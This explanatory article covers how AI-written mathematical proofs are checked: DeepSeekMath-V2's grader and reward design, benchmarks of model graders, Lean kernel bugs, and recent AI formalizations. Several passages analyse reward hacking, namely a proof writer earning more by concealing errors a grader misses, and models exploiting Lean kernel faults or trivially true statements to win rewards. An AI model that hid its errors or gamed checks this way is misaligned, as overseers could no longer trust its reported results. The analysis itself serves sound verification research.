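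Meta-verification catches faults that the verifier wrongly reports, but not faults that it misses. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only R_score can penalise a missed fault, and only if the label is right.

### Rewarding the writer for admitting errors

The grader's score became the reward for the proof writer. When the writer assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the grader easily found flaws. The researchers therefore required it to add a self-assessment to each proof, and used this reward:

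R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the grader's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the writer's score for its own proof matches the grader's and the faults the writer lists are real.

If the grader gives a proof 0, a writer that claimed full marks earns 0, while one that gave itself 0 and described the real faults earns 0.24. If the grader gives 0.5, claiming full marks earns 0.50 and an accurate self-assessment earns 0.62. If the grader gives full marks, a writer that also claimed full marks earns 1.

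These incentives depend on how good the grader is. Suppose the writer has noticed a fatal error that the grader will miss with probability *p*. Concealing it earns *p* on average. Admitting it earns 0.24 if the grader finds the error and 0.76 if it does not, which averages 0.24 + 0.52*p*. Concealing the error therefore earns more when the grader misses such errors more than half the time.

### Labels without people

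As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and human labelling took longer. The researchers first showed annotators several of the grader's analyses of each proof, so that people could review suggested faults instead of searching for them. They then automated the review as well:

1. The grader analyses the proof *n* times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports faults *m* times. The analysis is valid if most of these checks confirm it.
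3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

Shao and colleagues do not give *n*, *m* or *k*. Suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2, and that six analyses find no faults while two score the proof 0 for faults that the meta-verifier confirms. The rule labels the proof 0, although a majority vote would accept it.

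In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling altogether. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they publish no figures. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that its own machine-made proof labels matched human verdicts between 50% and 87% of the time in small samples, depending on the competition, the model and the method. DeepSeek's procedure is different and may do better.

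### What repeated grading can and cannot find

The automatic labels are based on what the model learned in pretraining, the experts' earlier scores, and extra computation. They contain no new information from people or from a proof assistant such as Lean, which supplies the labels in LeanPRM.

Using more computation to reread a proof can reveal many flaws that a single reading misses. If a flaw has a 10% chance of being noticed in one reading, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent readings will notice it. If the chance per reading is 1%, the chance over 64 readings is 47%. Training the grader on the resulting label can teach it to find in one reading what previously took dozens.

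But if the grader never detects a certain kind of flaw, more readings will not help. A proof with that flaw gets a label of 1, the grader trains on that label, and the writer receives the full reward for similar proofs.

Graders miss some flaws repeatedly. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. A majority vote over five judgements did not fix this, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

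Different models can also miss the same flaw. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about the numbers *a* + *b*√5, where *a* and *b* are rational. The proof had to show that a certain kind of map leaves every rational number unchanged, but it assumed this instead. A human expert gave it half marks, while all seven model judges missed the circular argument. The claim is true and easy to prove properly, which may be why they missed the flaw. If DeepSeek's procedure had used these seven readings, it would have labelled the proof correct.

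A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth, if *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and a higher correlation among the most accurate judges. Neither study was specifically about proofs, and the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges applies to averages and votes, whereas DeepSeek's rule needs only a few readings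 to find the fault. Still, runs of one model probably share more errors than runs of different models.

Giving each reading a different task may help more than repeating the same one. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One prompt asked it to look for false lemmas, and another asked it to try to repair the proof. Using 12 prompts, the model found all but three of the errors, compared with only 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The researchers had tuned the prompts on these same proofs, so the result is probably optimistic. The prompts were also too strict to use alone, and with some of them the model rejected more than a third of correct proofs.

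### Competition results

For its hardest test, DeepSeekMath-V2 began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth in the latter. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors on the other, scoring 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

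Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and that the model usually identified real faults in its other proofs. This is the best evidence for the grader because experts made the final judgement, but it covers only 24 problems, all with known solutions.

Some of the other results are less independent. DeepSeekMath-V2 also outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, but DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs. This gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an advantage, because its proof writer was trained to satisfy that grader.

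### Marking schemes help more than repetition

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much outside information helps a grader. Its benchmark, ProofBench, contains 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Five people with experience at the level of the Putnam or a national Olympiad scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. The table shows how closely OpenAI's o3 matched their scores in a single reading.

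| What o3 had besides the proof and general instructions | Average error, in points | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 0.92 too high |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 too high |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 0.38 too low |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.01 too low |

Without either document, o3 overscored the worst proofs the most. It gave proofs that experts had scored 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points more than it did with both documents.

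Ma and colleagues built their final grader, ProofGrader, by running o3 five times with both documents and taking the median score. This reduced the average error from 0.98 for a single run to 0.93, less than a tenth of the reduction from adding the documents. Part of the gain from the documents came from o3 using the same marking scheme as the experts, and it was less accurate with a different scheme. DeepSeek's grader uses neither document, since an open problem has no reference solution.

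ProofGrader's score was within one point of the expert score for 78% of proofs, while two experts scoring the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Experts also disagree about research-level proofs. In *IMProofBench* (2025), human graders gave the same progress score, on a scale from 0 to 3, in only 56% of comparisons.

An imperfect grader can still help choose among proofs. Ma and colleagues had ProofGrader pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7. The best possible choices averaged 4.62, while those made by a version of o3 that only judged proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

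But models may be biased toward their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average but was nearly unbiased on o3's, though o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low. Such bias is a concern for DeepSeekMath-V2 because its writer starts each round of training as a copy of its grader.

### Most graders accept too many flawed proofs

QEDBench, the benchmark by Gonzalez and colleagues, uses 272 university-level problems. Its 48 human graders, all with doctoral-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours scoring proofs by five models. The graders passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including three quarters of those the graders had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, passed 38% of the proofs the graders had failed.

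A grader can come close to the experts' pass rate and still get many verdicts wrong. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, close to the experts' figure, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. About a fifth of its verdicts were therefore wrong, but most of the errors cancelled out in the total. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between a machine grader's average scores for 14 models and those of human experts, but errors in individual grades could cancel out in these averages too.

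The errors also depended on the field. In combinatorics, some judges gave much higher scores than the experts. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too harsh, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that mathematicians leave out.

Better instructions did not solve the problem. The judges used two rubrics, one that allowed standard graduate-level theorems and a stricter one for students on a particular course. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second. The experts had used only the first, so a judge that fully applied the stricter one should have agreed with them noticeably less. GPT-5.2 Pro seems to have graded mostly by its own standard.

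In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also checked whether graders found the right faults. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training annotated 888 proofs and separated fatal errors from easily repaired ones. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the grader's explanation matched the experts' analysis well enough.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
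|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |

The first three graders accepted at least half of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of these but rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about details such as steps that proofs customarily omit. Naik and colleagues describe two ways graders miss errors. Some repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, while others supply a missing justification and then credit the proof with it.

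These proofs were harder to grade than most, because Kong and colleagues chose ones on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. This selection would also have dropped any flawed proof that the smaller model accepted every time, so the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring flaws that repeated grading can't find.

The same team trained that smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. Training raised its balanced F1 on 94 held-out proofs from 61.5 to 79.1. When the researchers accepted a proof only if the model accepted it in all eight readings, the score rose to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. This rule raised the share of flawed proofs caught from 77% to 85% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

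### Having experts check the accepted proofs

Strict graders sometimes do much better. *QED* (2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which a GPT-5.5 grader accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists then accepted all 17. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker that caught all 10 flawed proofs but passed only 8 of the 11 valid ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap grader, was also strict, passing slightly fewer ProofBench proofs than the experts did.

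Seventeen proofs are too few to show that errors are rare. Even if 16% of the proofs a grader accepts are flawed, a random sample of 17 will contain no flawed proofs about 5% of the time. DeepSeek could test its automatic labels in the same way, by having experts read a random sample of the proofs its procedure labelled 1. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are flawed, the experts would need to read about 300 proofs and find no flaws. That would take about 750 hours at Hard2Verify's rate of two and a half hours per solution.

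## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: how a machine checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from stated axioms and rules, so it can check a proof that no expert has read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Microsoft developed one such program, Lean, in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. Mathematicians soon took it up.

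Somebody has to write the proof in Lean's own language, including every detail that a human reader would fill in. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that this takes several days or weeks for a one-page textbook proof, even when Lean already has all the concepts. Some mathematicians still thought the effort worthwhile. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked the Lean community to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew his area well enough to vouch for it. Half a year later he learned that the proof was correct.

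In 2026, AI models took over much of this work. Researchers call it autoformalization when a program translates ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language.

### A short proof in Lean

This Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
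  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. The next two lines are the statement: for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* is even and *b* is even, then *a* + *b* is even. The last three lines are the proof:

1. Since *a* is even, *a* = *m* + *m* for some *m*.
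2. Since *b* is even, *b* = *n* + *n* for some *n*.
3. Therefore *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*), so *a* + *b* is even. A built-in routine called omega does the arithmetic.

Lean expands these three lines into a much longer proof made of very basic inferences. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks each inference. The rest of Lean only produces proofs for the kernel to check. If omega has a bug and produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it and the theorem stays unproved. For the same reason, nobody has to trust a language model that writes Lean code.

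If the author types *m* + *n* + 1 in the last line, the proof must show that *a* + *b* equals a number two larger than itself. Lean reports an error at that point because omega cannot prove this. If the author leaves out step 2, Lean reports that *n* is undefined. An author who wants to fill a gap later can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean then accepts the file with a warning.

An error message may mean only that the proof lacks a detail a mathematician would have supplied without thinking about it, so it does not show that the claim is false.

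### What people still have to trust

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem if the proof contains a placeholder, an unusual axiom or a bad definition, or if the kernel has a fault.

A single command, `#print axioms`, lists everything a proof assumes, including any `sorry` placeholder. Most of Mathlib relies on at most three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation. Of the three, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together.

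*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why people should read this list. It presents a very short file that Lean marked as correct. The file used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and accept the result. One text-handling function returned an empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the original string. That made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, for trusting the compiler.

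An extra assumption can also be legitimate. ChatGPT found a counterexample that settled a question of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized it. The formal proof assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages, so it proved only that the counterexample follows from that theorem. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean users' forum, accepts that some earlier results are too hard to formalize, but estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

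The kernel cannot detect a bad definition. If the short file defined every number as even, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. Contradictory assumptions in a statement are just as bad, because they make any conclusion provable. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which can take a lot of work when a theorem is new.

Kernel faults are harder for users to notice, and people found several in 2026 with help from AI. In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways.

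Another fault that month was more serious. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes how Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers. The file contained no placeholders, but it exploited a gap in the kernel's treatment of certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of his report. In September, the Lean project reported fixes for three kernel faults found by adversarial testing with AI, probably including both from July.

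Comparator, the usual tool for checking an untrusted proof, did not stop Kumar's exploit. It checks that a file proves exactly the statement in a reference file and uses no extra axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again, away from the code that produced it, so it shares the kernel's faults. Nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, did not have the fault Kumar exploited. But according to Lean, Kumar also showed how to write a proof that exploited both the Lean fault and an unrelated nanoda fault.

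Two separately written kernels are very unlikely to both accept an honest mistake, since it would have to hit a fault in each. Deliberate cheating is more of a concern in AI training, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the same reward for exploiting a kernel fault as for a valid proof. AI has already helped people find such faults. Developers can respond by fixing the kernel and rechecking every saved proof.

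### Eleven days in August

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. The proof published in 1995 is 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

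Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024. His grant runs for five years, and he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. On August 7, 2026, a small team at Anthropic began formalizing the whole proof using dozens of copies of its model Claude. The team finished on August 17.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. It adapts 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier Lean proof for some exponents.

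Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped build. Each theorem is a card in a shared tree. An agent proving one card can assume the statements of the cards below it, which other agents prove. This is the same idea as splitting an argument into sub-claims, except that the kernel also checks whether the sub-claims imply the conclusion. Ought's participants failed to notice that the sub-claims did not imply the conclusion in an argument about a film review.

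Before working on a card, agents usually checked whether its statement was true, but they sometimes approved false statements. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent found that it had approved another false lemma because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

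Such mistakes wasted time but could not make the final theorem false. Nobody can prove a false lemma in Lean unless the kernel has a fault, so everything that depended on the lemma would have stayed unfinished. In DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling, by contrast, a flawed proof gets full marks if the grader never detects the flaw.

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved after compiling each card separately, against only the statements directly below it, so the work was not yet fully checked. The next morning the team recompiled every card from source. The day after that, they built the whole tree as a single Lean project, which would have failed if the proof used a placeholder or any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator and nanoda then also accepted the result. The build also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so no odd definition deeper in the proof could have weakened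 the conclusion.

### Kevin Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard compiled the proof himself and ran comparator on it, and it passed. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and most number theorists were completely sure. He thinks it matters for what it shows about autoformalization. He expects that if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it will check new research as people write it and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly proved.

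The pace of formalization had been increasing all year. Mathlib took nine years to reach 2.3 million lines, or about 700 lines a day. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided GPT-5.6 Sol to a complete formalization of the Erdős counterexample, this time without assuming any unproved theorem. It was 1.2 million lines long and took three weeks, or about 57,000 lines a day. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem averaged more than a million lines a day.

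Line counts exaggerate the difference, because Mathlib's contributors write for reuse and Claude's agents often repeated one another's work. Claude estimates that about a fifth of the lines in its proof files are verbatim copies of code elsewhere in the project.

On November 9, Anthropic researchers announced that they could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. That is almost nine times as fast. But the first proof had been public for two months by then. Unless the new run had no access to it, the 30-hour figure is weak evidence of how long it would take to formalize a proof for the first time.

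Formal proofs have already changed what Buzzard is willing to read. Another of his blog posts, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), describes how a colleague sent him a 12-page argument by GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If correct, it answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry with a counterexample. Buzzard refused to read AI-written mathematics that was not in Lean. Four hours later the colleague sent a 1,076-line Lean file that Anthropic's model Fable had written.

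Buzzard first checked that the file would not damage his computer, since Lean is also an ordinary programming language. He then confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it actually claimed a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. This took him under five minutes, whereas each First Proof solution had taken about a day and a half of specialist time.

### The false claim that Buzzard missed

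The same post describes a mistake that Buzzard had overlooked. He wanted Lean code for part of his Fermat project, the theory of finite flat group schemes. He gave classic papers on the subject to Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. He read the document without noticing an error, then passed it to the makers of Logos, a formalization tool, the day before a workshop.

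On the first day of the workshop, they told Buzzard that one claim was false and that the tool had found an explicit counterexample. He looked at it and agreed. The models' description of a standard construction was wrong, and he corrected the document.

Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the claim wrong rather than simply failing to verify the argument. A step grader needs the same distinction, because a step that Lean rejects may be false or may only need more detail. A proof that the step is false justifies the label "incorrect", but a rejection alone does not.

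This is one anecdote, and the false claim came from language models, not a published paper. Buzzard does not report how many other claims the tool checked, or whether it missed any. He could judge the counterexample once he saw it, so he was competent to judge the claim and had only overlooked the error. Lean can also settle claims that a reader is not competent to judge, but this episode is not an example.

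### Finite simple groups and 26 textbooks

In early November, the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. Mathematicians wrote the proof over many years, and it fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine says that no human had fully understood it.

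Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. If the company's own count is right, these errors were in papers that people had already refereed, and none of them invalidated the classification.

The final statement of the classification is harder for people to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who has learned some algebra can read Fermat's equation. The classification lists infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, the largest with more than 10⁵³ elements, and someone has to confirm that the Lean definitions describe the right groups. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work but does not explain how they checked it. The one expert it quotes, Johan Commelin, directs the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, and said that Axiom had "done impressive things".

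In May of the same year, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, and experts found many errors in the work. Lean's kernel checks every inference, but it does not check whether a theorem in Lean is the one in the textbook. A definition may be too narrow, or a statement may include an extra assumption that makes it easy to prove. A project can also contain placeholders for missing proofs.

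Quanta Magazine does not say which kinds of error the experts found, and attributes the later successes to better AI systems. The tasks also differ in how much people have to check. Only the final statement in the Fermat project had to match what mathematicians meant, but every definition and theorem in a textbook is part of the result, so people may have to compare thousands of statements with the book.

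By that standard, the Fermat project would have failed too. Its versions of theorems by Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others cover only the cases that the proof needs, and its documentation includes a warning against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems. These restricted versions are enough for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but using them in place of the general theorems in a textbook would be an error.

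Axiom has also formalized textbooks, including the Stacks Project, a huge open-source work on algebraic geometry. The experts approved of these formalizations too, so Meta's failure does not show that textbooks cannot be formalized.

### A verdict on a proof that nobody has read

Fermat's Last Theorem is weak evidence that Lean can settle a question that people can't, because people had already settled it. A better case is the proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott claimed a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. By November 10, 2026, a formal proof had confirmed it, according to Quanta Magazine.

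The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, is a more extreme case. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

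A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. They had run several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, and had worked from an export of the proof that could not run hidden code.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published separate checks. All 175,187 files passed, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The statement also matched one already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that Mathlib statement the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

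The people who ran these checks did not have to understand the argument, which is why a proof assistant can check proofs that human annotators cannot judge. A referee's verdict is limited by the referee's knowledge of the field, while the kernel applies the same rules to a proof about even numbers and to one that no human could finish reading. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is much less work when those are already in Mathlib.

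Mathematicians may want more than a machine's confirmation that a proof is correct. On November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Buzzard is also continuing his own Fermat project, partly because he promised a document that helps people explore the modern proof, and Claude's code does not provide one.

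The kernel checks the steps of the Lean proof, not the sentences of the original, which is a problem for step grading. The 96 errors in the finite simple group papers suggest that a written proof can contain a false step that its formal version repairs or avoids. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Claude's proof with the papers it follows. Some Lean results matched the papers closely, while others covered only special cases or used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated established an error in the papers or in the Lean code. But where the Lean proof differs from a paper, the kernel's acceptance of a Lean theorem can't be used to grade the corresponding step in the paper.

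## OpenAI's October 2026 proofs: what people still have to check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half of specialist time on each solution of at most 12 pages. At that rate, one specialist would need nearly five years to check all 722 manuscripts, one of which is 199 pages long. OpenAI also published Lean proofs of many results, which replace much of this checking. But people still have to check that each Lean theorem matches the manuscript's claim and read the manuscripts that have no Lean proof.

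The manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, but nobody outside the company can test this without the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating such claims as unverified until others can replicate them.

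Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. With one main result per family, that is about 156 of 372, which leaves about 216 without a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third but does not say what it counted. The 42% figure is better because the repository states what was counted and holds the Lean files. Leech and colleagues had already reported 42% on October 10, seven weeks before Infobae did on November 29, so either OpenAI added few Lean proofs in between or the published figure is out of date.

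A main result can also solve only a special case of a problem, and a Lean proof of that result leaves the rest of the problem open. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems fully and special cases of another 27%.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7. A sign error invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating a citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's November article says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. That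 article still counted only three withdrawn manuscripts.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign. But this was a single error, and most of the main results had no Lean proof, so the error could easily have been in that group by chance. The press reports do not say whether any of the 14 revised manuscripts had Lean proofs. Some could have, because a manuscript can omit a hypothesis or cite an outdated paper even when the Lean proof is sound.

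### When a Lean theorem is true but trivial

Statement fidelity means that a formal statement has the same meaning as the claim people intended. Lean cannot check this because it has only the formal statement.

A conjecture by Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus shows how easily fidelity can fail. It says that for every whole number *n* from 2 upward, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/*x*, where *x* is a positive whole number. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Someone might write this in Lean as:

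```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

This looks right but doesn't state the conjecture, because Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number (ℕ) by another. If *n* is 5 or more, 4 / n is therefore 0, and choosing 2 for *x*, *y* and *z* makes the right side 0 as well. The cases *n* = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. The kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. Writing `(4 / n : ℚ)` instead makes Lean use ordinary fractions and restores the conjecture.

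A missing condition can have the same effect. Suppose someone asks a model to prove or disprove Fermat's Last Theorem but forgets to require positive numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the model can "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Sometimes a condition is already missing from the source. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects Erdős's problems. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the version without the condition, which is easier because it follows from a known result. Comparing the Lean statement with either of those two papers would not have revealed the omission.

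Faulty statements are especially harmful when a model works through a long list of hard problems, because the faulty ones are often the easiest to prove. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean. Suppose seven statements (2%) on a list of this size were accidentally trivial. An agent that proved those seven as well as nine real problems would appear to have solved 16, but almost half of its successes would be worthless.

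Checking statements is usually much less work than checking proofs. In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that readers could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. TauCetiProject, a Lean project, has AI reviewers look for mistranslated and vacuous statements. These reviewers should catch many slips like the rounding error above, though an AI reviewer may have the same misunderstanding as the model that wrote the statement.

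As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. Confirming a match takes far more work for some results than for others.

### Nine lines for a 199-page paper

The longest-standing problem in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always 1/2. Earlier results had excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edge of this strip that narrows higher up. OpenAI's paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none can have a real part below 1/8 either, so the result excludes a quarter of the strip.

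The paper has 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues report that its Lean statement has only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. The claim for the zeta function alone can be even shorter:

```lean
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (hs : 7 / 8 < s.re) :
    riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

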